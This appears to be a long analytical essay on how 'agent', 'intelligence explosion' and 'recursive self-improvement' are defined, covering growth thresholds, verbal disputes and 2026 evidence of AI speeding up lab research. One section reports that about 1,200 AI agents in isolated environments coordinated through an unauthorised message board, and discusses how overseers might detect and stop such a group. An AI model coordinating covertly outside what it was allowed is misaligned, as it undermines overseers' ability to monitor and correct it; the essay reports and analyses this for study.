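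Someone who points at a thermostat as an example has not shown whether she means the device alone or the device together with its designers. Pointing again will not help, because she would point at the same box either way, just as Quine's linguist could not use pointing to work out whether a word meant a rabbit or its parts. She has to say where the system's boundary lies.

Counterexamples are a more serious problem, because if a rock is an agent in some frames, we can't simply point at a rock to show what an agent is not. Abel and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to choose a frame, but they mention the possibility, based on Dennett, of preferring frames that help us predict things. This would exclude the rock, because saying that it wants to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity. Yudkowsky similarly judges definitions by whether they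 help to predict an intelligence explosion.

The choice of frame is much less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues make it sound once someone has a purpose in mind. Someone who wants to know whether she can switch a machine off should draw the boundary around the machine and ask what it would do if it learned about the switch. If she wants to know whether the company that made it will build another one, she should draw the boundary around the company.

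### Which products the AI Agent Index includes

Anyone who surveys AI agents also needs some way to decide what to count. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) introduced a public database of AI agents that companies and researchers had released by the end of 2024. Its compilers used a series of questions based on four characteristics of agency rather than proposing a definition, and the last step let them include systems that did not strictly fit. They included 67 systems, according to the AI Agent Index website.

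For the latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, also declined to choose a definition, but they made the criteria more precise. A system must meet all four of these:

- Autonomy: it does most of a task by itself, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls in doing so, such as running a program or searching a database.
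- Interaction with its environment: it can choose its tools and make changes on a computer instead of only talking to users.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A candidate must also be important enough, for example because people search for it often or because its developer is worth at least a billion dollars. Finally, it must be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and suitable for general tasks. Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates and included 30. They included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because it can do many other kinds of work by writing code, but excluded GitHub Copilot because they class it as useful only for programming.

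These rules suit a guide to widely used products, but they could mislead someone who treated the index as a census. The total fell from 67 to 30 because Staufer and colleagues wanted to cover fewer systems in more depth, not because agents had become rarer. Of the 30, 24 had been released or had gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. The rule about public availability also excludes any system that a company uses only internally, such as an AI that does research inside the company that built it. That is the kind of agent most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

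The index also counts products separately even when they share a model. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Someone worried that a flaw in one model could affect many products might prefer to count the families, while someone watching what the agents do might count every running copy, and a single product can have thousands.

### When many agents act together

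*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, working in separate isolated environments, had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. This raises the question of whether they had become one agency in Yudkowsky's sense.

Coordination alone would not make a group an agent. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road, but each is going somewhere different. The group also would not qualify just by passing Kenton's test, which requires it to change its behaviour when its actions stop working. A market does this too. If oil becomes scarce, its price rises and people drive less, though they have no common goal.

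A better sign would be agents giving up some of their own success for the group, as worker bees do when they die defending a hive. Yudkowsky mentions insect colonies and human brains as wholes whose parts don't seem to conflict the way members of human groups do. He thinks this is because the parts share a genetic fate. Copies of a single AI model might have equally little reason to conflict, but they might have different goals if people gave them different tasks.

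Dennett's test suggests an experiment. Suppose the overseers closed the channel the agents used to communicate. If the agents were merely helping one another with separate tasks, we would expect many of them to go back to working alone. If they were pursuing a plan together, we would expect them to look for another channel and divide up the work again. The second result would be good evidence that they formed an agency, at least for as long as the plan lasted. Barandiaran and colleagues could still deny it, arguing that the group did not maintain itself and existed only because a company kept its members running.

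To estimate how fast such a group could improve, we need to know how often one agent's discovery helps the others, which their messages might show. We don't need to know whether the group is one agency. But anyone trying to stop it would, because if the agents are separate, switching off half of them stops half of the work, while if they form one agency, the remaining half might take over the whole plan.

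## Replacing the disputed word with a measurable threshold

Many people who write about an intelligence explosion choose something measurable, such as economic growth, and say that a disputed word applies once the measurement passes a stated number. Researchers may never agree on whether 1,200 cooperating agents form one agency, for example, but they could probably agree on how many tasks those agents finished last week. With a threshold, two people with opposite theories of intelligence can bet on whether the event will happen and later find out who won.

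They have had less success agreeing on the words and the numbers. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of about thirty terms from 28 publications, from Good's in 1965 to two from June 2026. Most of the terms appear in only one publication. The seven that caught on include "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement" and "explosive growth". The other three date from 2025 and are "software intelligence explosion" (one driven by better software alone), "superhuman AI researcher" and "ASARA" (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Twelve of the 28 publications appeared in 2025 or 2026, so some of the other new terms may still spread.

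Even the terms that caught on have several meanings. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised "the Singularity" in 1993, used it for the point where our old models of the world stop working. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used "singularities" in 2019 for machine intelligence or economic output that becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord similarly reserves the word for a curve with a vertical asymptote. Genewein and colleagues observe that people commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity.

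### Three thresholds for economic growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus defines "singularity" as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets a higher threshold. It calls growth explosive when gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rises by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. In the historical data that Davidson uses, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step. Davidson's short introduction to the work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, says that the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3% growth and every two or three years at 30%. Nothing in particular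 happens at 30%, and Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a range of about 20% to 30% to define "transformative AI".

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

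Suppose the world economy gradually speeds up and settles at 25% annual growth, so that output doubles about every 3.1 years (log 2 / log 1.25). Nordhaus would call this a singularity, Davidson would say that growth is not explosive, and Christiano would call it a slow takeoff, because output doubles within four years but never within one. All three could accept the same growth figures, but a reader who saw only their labels might think they were describing different economies.

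| World economy | Nordhaus: singularity? | Davidson: explosive growth? | Christiano: slow or fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up gradually and settles at 25% a year | Yes | No | Slow |
| Speeds up gradually and settles at 40% a year | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Grows 3% a year, then doubles within a single year | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Grows 3% a year for ever | No | No | Fast, if read literally |

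Christiano clearly did not intend the last answer in the table. It arises because he defined fast takeoff as the negation of slow takeoff, and an economy that never speeds up fails the test for a slow one. The negation is useful because it also covers a machine that takes over too suddenly to appear in the output figures. But anyone using the test to settle a bet should add that it applies only if powerful AI arrives.

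Davidson's test has a similar gap. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output recovered to 85 the next year, growth that year would be about 42%, enough to pass the test. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu closed the gap in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which in this example means exceeding 130.

Davidson's use of the term has changed too. In a 2026 paper with three other economists, which Cunningham quotes, growth is "explosive" when it is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. An economy whose growth rate settles at 40% is explosive by the 2021 definition but not by this one. An economy whose growth rate rises from 3% by a tenth of a percentage point each year is explosive by the 2026 definition from the start, but would take 270 years to reach 30%.

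A numerical definition can be compared with history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, generalised Christiano's test by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Such a sudden acceleration would therefore be very unusual, but perhaps not unprecedented.

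### When output and AI come apart

Christiano wanted to know whether advanced AI would arrive as a breakthrough in a small group or as a continuous acceleration across the economy. World output is only a proxy for this, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it could be misleading. AI might improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output. Once it became large enough to matter, output might double within a year, which would count as a fast takeoff under the test even though the technology had made no sudden advance.

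A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* disputed this with a simple model. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later the total is 1 + 3 = 4, the first doubling within one year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would have completed the doubling, making the takeoff just barely slow.

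The result changes if AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is 1/8, and takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. The total rose by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same steady rate throughout. In this model, a takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, is growing about tenfold a year. If AI's economic output kept pace with that, a smooth trend would count as a fast takeoff. They also say that capabilities may grow much more slowly than compute, in which case the commenter could be right.

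An economy can also cross a growth threshold without anything that Yudkowsky would call an intelligence explosion. Hanson's economy of copied human brains would easily pass 20% and 30%, yet nobody in it is smarter than the smartest person alive today. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whom Cunningham also quotes, argue that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines without getting any better at thinking.

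In the opposite case, AI transforms research but growth stays below the threshold. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace human workers completely. Growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the second world. Added to the usual 3%, that would make about 7%, roughly a third of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. RAND presents its results as an upper bound on the economic benefit.

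Anthropic expects something similar, at least at first. *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company, predicts that bottlenecks will still set the pace for most people even if AI research runs "at the speed of compute". It points out that finding out what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however much intelligence is available.

The way people measure output can also hide progress. Suppose households spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and the price of everything else stays the same. What they used to buy now costs 55% as much, so they can afford about 1.8 times as much of it. If AI made those things ten thousand times cheaper instead, households could still afford only about twice as much, so output measured this way would hardly reflect the far greater progress.

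### Milestones for automated research

For these reasons, people who want early warning of an explosion often look at AI research itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced the term "ASARA" for AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden defined it more exactly. Their ASARA can replace a company's entire research staff with 30 AI systems per person, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI systems, which together would do 900,000 years of human thinking in a year.

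Research would not go 900 times as fast, because the AIs would have to wait for experiments and would often have the same ideas. Davidson and Houlden needed exact numbers to simulate what happens after such a system arrives, and they say the simulation relies heavily on guesswork. A company whose AI replaced each researcher with 20 copies would miss the threshold, but missing it would not be reassuring.

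The forecasting project *AI 2027* took a similar approach. In April 2025 it defined a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches the best person in the field, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. By December it had replaced "faster" and "many" with 30 times the speed and 30 times the number of agents. It also defined a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the superhuman researcher by twice the gap between the superhuman researcher and an AI version of a company's median researcher. If the median researcher scored 10 on some scale and the best scored 30, the superintelligent one would score 70, but the definition is precise only for someone who has such a scale.

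Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen if somebody removed the people or the machines, rather than with a scale. The milestones apply to any sector, including AI research.

- Adequacy: without any humans, the machines could just barely keep producing something.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans.
- Supremacy: removing the humans would make the sector more productive.

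Parity cannot come before adequacy, because until the AIs are adequate, removing the humans stops all progress, and removing the AIs can't do more harm than that. AI has reached supremacy in chess, since a person who overrules a modern chess program nearly always makes its play worse.

These thresholds are hard to measure because nobody is going to remove the humans. A company could test adequacy by giving its researchers a month off, but testing parity also requires a trial without the AIs, and the result would depend on how long people had to adjust. Programmers who had not written code by hand for two years might be nearly helpless in the first week and much better after six months. Parity could therefore result partly from people losing practice as well as from machines improving.

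*When AI Builds Itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the ability of an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet". Clark (2026) discussed the article that same month in the newsletter *Import AI 460* and distinguished two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI can autonomously design its successor. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI companies speeds up at a compounding rate. Clark thought the prosaic version had begun at Anthropic, mainly because the company was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, but he called the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

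In June 2026 the same person co-wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and wrote separately that a preliminary form of it had. The two statements don't contradict each other, but quoting only one will give a very different impression of how far Anthropic had got than quoting only the other. Neither sense of the term has much in common with Mahoney's endless sequence of improving programs. Ord uses the term more broadly than either statement does, for everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done entirely by AI.

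At a meeting in October 2026, a working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the members soon realised they had to be clearer about what the term meant. If it covered any process in which AI does some of the steps and speeds up the rest, it seemed to have happened already. If it meant that AI does everything, they had to decide whether the term still applied when people supply the hardware or approve each step.

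Human approval is an awkward case because it can be real or nominal. Conitzer compares it with a judge's bail decision after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If the judge never goes against the label, the human decision makes no practical difference. An AI company could likewise employ a person who approves every proposal, and so formally stay below the maximalist threshold.

"Successor" also needs a careful definition. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. It then made improvements when he asked for them. A definition that required only an AI to build another AI would count this case, although it is not alarming, because the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it.

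### A threshold on the feedback loop

The milestones above describe what an AI can do or how much people help it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the threshold on the feedback between one improvement and the next. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χa / σ

where a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and release, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Like k, R has its threshold at 1: above it, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below it they fade.

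Suppose a small gain could raise later productivity by 2% but makes further progress 1% harder. If 60% of the benefit is realized, R is 0.6 × 2 / 1 = 1.2. If reviewers can't keep up and only 40% is realized, R is 0.8.

In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes progress faster without changing R. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly with R at 0.8, and another could pass 1 without anyone noticing an acceleration. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better AI researcher, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, however much the company spends. R can also fall below 1 again as the remaining discoveries get harder.

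This threshold also separates self-amplification from autonomy. A company whose staff check and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently may have an R above 1 even with people involved at every stage, while a fully autonomous system may have an R below 1 if its ideas usually fail in testing. Only the company's progress would be self-amplifying, although the company would not meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

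Burtsev's test is closer than any growth rate to what Yudkowsky wanted to ask about, but it is much harder to apply because nobody publishes R the way statistical agencies publish yearly output figures. Burtsev acknowledges that existing evaluations measure parts of the loop without showing how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later development.

### How wording moves forecasts

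Small changes in how a threshold is worded can make a large difference to forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

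Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Perhaps "every task" made people think of a list of technical problems and "every occupation" made them think of nurses and plumbers. The forecasts are out of date, since the researchers gave them before AI had solved any major open problem in mathematics, but the gap still shows that quoting a date without the question can mislead.

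One person's forecasts of when machines will improve themselves can show the same sensitivity to wording. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He did not expect it in 2026, but he thought a model that was not among the most advanced might train its own successor within a year or two. A month later, as we have seen, he thought the prosaic version had already started.

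Cunningham's survey dates *Import AI 455* to May 2025, but the newsletter is dated 4 May 2026 and discusses models released that spring. The wrong date makes it seem that Clark allowed more than three and a half years for full automation, when he allowed a little over two and a half.

Economists' forecasts depend on whether they are asked about average or peak growth. Davidson reports a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. An average that low could still include a period of explosive growth. If output per person grew by 2% a year for 70 years from 2021 and then by 30% a year for the last nine, the average would be about 4.9%. The experts would probably have thought this unlikely too, but nobody asked them. Davidson notes that the survey also did not mention advanced AI.

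Names can mislead even when the threshold is clear. In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects on the economy before it becomes extremely powerful, so those effects come sooner than they would in a fast takeoff. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take the term to mean that advanced AI is further away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses an older scale, set out by AI Impacts, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A five-year takeoff could therefore be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.

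### Who decides that a threshold has been met

Some definitions look measurable but are hard to apply. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" suggests that the work can be counted. In January 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, discussed a claim by the policy writer Dean Ball that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition, or nearly did. Cotra, among others, disagreed and took the dispute as a reason to set out clearer milestones. To settle the dispute by counting, the two sides would have had to agree on how to divide work into units, whether to weight the units by wages, and how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows.

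OpenAI's goal for 2026 raised the same difficulty. The company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had one. The claim may well be fair, but interns vary a great deal, and people usually expect one to learn over a summer, which is different from finishing a set number of tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that in October its agents had completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The agents therefore qualified if an intern has to finish a third of such tasks, but narrowly failed if it has to finish half.

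The company judged whether it had met its own goal, and its reputation was at stake. Growth thresholds are better in this respect, because the statisticians who measure output have no particular interest in whether Davidson or Christiano is right. But the thresholds are less useful as a warning, because output figures are published after the event and may not shift until AI research has already changed completely.

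OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Success would be much easier to check if the company published a sample of the research tasks now, along with the success rate it expects and the amount of human help it will allow, and asked an outside organisation to run the test. People could still argue about whether a system that passed was really a researcher, but they would know what it had done.

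## Separating disagreement about words from disagreement about facts

When people know exactly what a machine has done and still argue about what to call it, they may be having the kind of argument William James described in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves round, keeping the trunk between them. The argument is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and that he doesn't if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. That should end the argument, because everyone already agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved.

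Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, because the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over words. But Chalmers notes in *Verbal Disputes* that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. If one person thought the animal was a mouse, defining "round" more carefully would not settle whether the man had gone round a squirrel. People who argue about whether AI is "improving itself" may likewise disagree about what the phrase means, what the machines are doing, or both.

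### Barring the disputed word

James settled his case by spelling out two meanings, but people often can't say what they mean by a word. Chalmers recommends the "method of elimination," which doesn't require them to.

1. Stop using the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
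3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about facts, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable people who came to agree about it would then agree about the original claim. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim if they drop the word "murderer". People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else about it once they drop the word "planet".

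One disagreement over "superintelligence" looks like the one over whether Pluto is a planet. Bostrom and Chalmers differ on whether the word applies to a human mind running a thousand times faster than normal, but it is hard to find anything about the mind itself that they would dispute.

Sometimes the new sentence contains another disputed word, and the parties have to repeat the method. Someone who stops using "self-improvement" may say instead that an AI does research "autonomously". She then has to replace that word too by saying how often a person steps in and what that person decides.

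Yudkowsky gave much the same advice in a 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*. In the party game Taboo, a player gets a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying it or several related words. Yudkowsky recommends likewise describing what you mean without using any word that is causing trouble. His example is the argument about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one person says that the fall makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody hears it, and each can agree with the other.

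The method can fail when people have no other words for what they disagree about. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". If its speakers stop using that word, they can no longer state their moral disagreements, but they still have them. He thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts. Lanier's refusal to call machines intelligent might be an example. If he means that machines are not conscious, he may have no other way to describe what he thinks they lack, so his inability to restate the disagreement would not mean that he and Yudkowsky agree.

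People can also find a remaining disagreement too easily. Two astronomers might disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way most useful for science, and settling this might settle whether Pluto is a planet. But it would do so only by settling how to use "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count their disagreement. He offers the method as a rule of thumb, and applying it still takes some judgement.

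### Numbering the senses

For arguments about what something is, Chalmers suggests a version of the method called the "subscript gambit". The parties replace the disputed word with one numbered term for each proposed definition and see whether they still disagree.

Vinding separates two senses of "intelligence", which we could number. Intelligence-1 is an individual's cognitive abilities, and intelligence-2 is the ability to achieve goals with whatever tools and helpers are available. A machine with more intelligence-2 than all of humanity could, almost by definition, design a better machine than people can. If it only has more intelligence-1 than any one person, the same claim needs evidence. Two people can disagree about that evidence without disagreeing about which sense is really intelligence.

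Chalmers expects some people to insist that they still disagree about what *really* counts as intelligence, freedom or the like. He replies that they can investigate how their community uses the word, but little else depends on the answer. He mentions Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. Yudkowsky would object that Ishmael's category is a poor guide to what whales are like inside. The two views are compatible, because Ishmael and a biologist can discuss how well a category helps us predict things, which is a factual matter, without using the word "fish".

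Numbering also exposes cases where people agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Many people might accept this sentence. One reader might think it allows an AI to design its successor as long as a manager approves the result, while another might think it requires people to understand each change. They would discover the difference only when a company approved a successor without understanding each change.

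Numbering each sense of a term can become unwieldy. Chalmers's paper grew out of a talk called "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", the number of definitions that sixteen yes-or-no choices produce. For recursive self-improvement, five such choices, which might include the questions about hardware and human approval that Conitzer's working group faced, would give 32 senses. Asking about the choices directly would be easier than remembering what "self-improvement-23" meant.

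### Why people may still fight over a word

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But some verbal disputes have serious consequences. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and Chalmers points out that calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change people's attitudes to it even when they already know what happened.

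The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that some disputes of this kind can go on forever even though no one is confused. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. Each is a complicated achievement that people value, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. Gallie imagined a sport in which the title of champion goes to the team that plays best, whatever the scores. Supporters who admire different styles of play never stop arguing about which team played best.

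To explain why the supporters are arguing about one thing and not just using "champions" in several senses, Gallie required an original exemplar, an earlier case whose authority all sides acknowledge. In the sport, this might be a past team that everyone admires. For democracy, he accepted a long tradition of revolts and reforms aimed at greater equality. The exemplar serves as a definition by example, keeping the rivals on the same subject while they disagree about the conditions a new case must meet.

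David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave a different account in 2013. They held that speakers who seem to be describing something may be negotiating how to use a word. One of their cases is an argument about whether Secretariat, a famous racehorse, was an athlete. The speakers agree about how fast the horse ran but disagree about whether a word that carries prestige should apply to animals. The method of elimination would correctly show that they don't disagree about the horse, but it would set aside the disagreement they care about.

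Plunkett and Sundell's account fits "superintelligence" better than Gallie's does. Nobody has built a machine that all sides accept as an example, and people who want to ban superintelligence are not competing to claim that they have achieved it. Supporters and critics of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced could agree about everything that OpenAI's Astra can do and still have good reason to argue about whether the word should cover it, because the bill carries a threat of prison. Gallie's account works better for "intelligence", because that word is a term of praise for a complicated achievement and everyone accepts human beings as an example.

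"Self-improvement" is mostly just ambiguous when forecasters use it, and they can fix that by numbering the senses. When someone writes the word into a rule, its meaning becomes a matter for negotiation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A rule that applied once AI began to improve itself would give companies a reason to favour a narrow sense of the word. Companies can also have a reason to favour a broad sense. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so had an interest in appearing to accelerate.

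Kaplan describes a proposal from Pachocki that would avoid the word, so nobody would have to decide whether self-improvement had begun. Companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A model might therefore become much better at AI research without crossing any limit on loss.

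### Had recursive self-improvement begun by December 2026?

To apply the method to this dispute, we first need examples that fix what the dispute is about. Both sides could agree that the term "intelligence explosion" covers Yudkowsky's AI that rewrites its own code, writes a better successor and keeps going without help, but not a programmer who uses a slightly better compiler. The leading AI companies of 2026 lie somewhere in between.

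Invertedpassion argues that "a crude form" of the process is already happening, and Clark said in June that the prosaic version had begun. On the other side, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the maximalist sense and says that "we are not there yet". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes of "full RSI" as something that a naive extrapolation puts less than a year away. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement.)

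If we bar the term and its abbreviation, each side has to describe what is happening inside the companies. At OpenAI, the agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the gains may come partly from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, and not only from better agents. Although the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, the agents still failed at 54% of them, down from 77%.

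OpenAI's staff attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, an AI contributed to its successor's design as well as doing routine work on it. The same staff complained about the agents' research judgement.

Anthropic's figures are similar but measure something else. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI. By the company's index, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and that the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

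METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate) and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate covers only clearly defined tasks and did not come from a controlled experiment. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

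People still had an important part in the work. In April, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

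Without the disputed term, the two sides might say the following.

| Subject | Someone who says it has begun | Someone who says it has not |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the work | Large and growing quickly | Large and growing quickly |
| Effect on progress | Probably about twice as fast at Anthropic | Probably about twice as fast at Anthropic |
| People's share of the work | They choose goals and check results, but each person now directs far more work | They choose goals and check results, so no AI builds its successor alone |
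| What happens next | Some expect rapid acceleration and some don't | Some expect rapid acceleration and some don't |

The first three rows contain differences of emphasis but no contradictions, so the disagreement about what had happened by December 2026 is mostly about words. Some people may doubt METR's estimate, but they could do so however they use the term.

A person's choice of words also doesn't reveal much about what they expect. Mowshowitz says the full process is still ahead, and is extremely worried. Anthropic says the same and thinks the trend is unlikely to stall. Someone else could say self-improvement began years ago and expect it to fade. A journalist who sorted experts by their answer to "Has it begun?" would group together people with very different forecasts.

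### The disagreement over returns

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil do disagree about what happens next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

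Later that month, Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed his forecast with Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different things. An AI could equal the best experts in every field some years before machines had taken over all work. But the two also disagree about what will happen, and Erdil attributes most of this disagreement to belief in a "software-only singularity". That term is also disputed, but he describes what he means by it. A company has a fixed number of computers and roughly fixed data. Its AIs find ways to use these more efficiently, which makes the AIs better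 at finding further ways, and the process continues until the company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this.

Kaplan's December post bears on whether software could matter that much. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Extra research by AIs would have had less to contribute if most gains had come from bigger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Patel can therefore cite the post on algorithmic progress, and Erdil can cite it on computing power.

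In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra research effort it took to double Anthropic's pace. A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that these matter equally, so without extra computing power for experiments, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this estimate to about ten times because the easier ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

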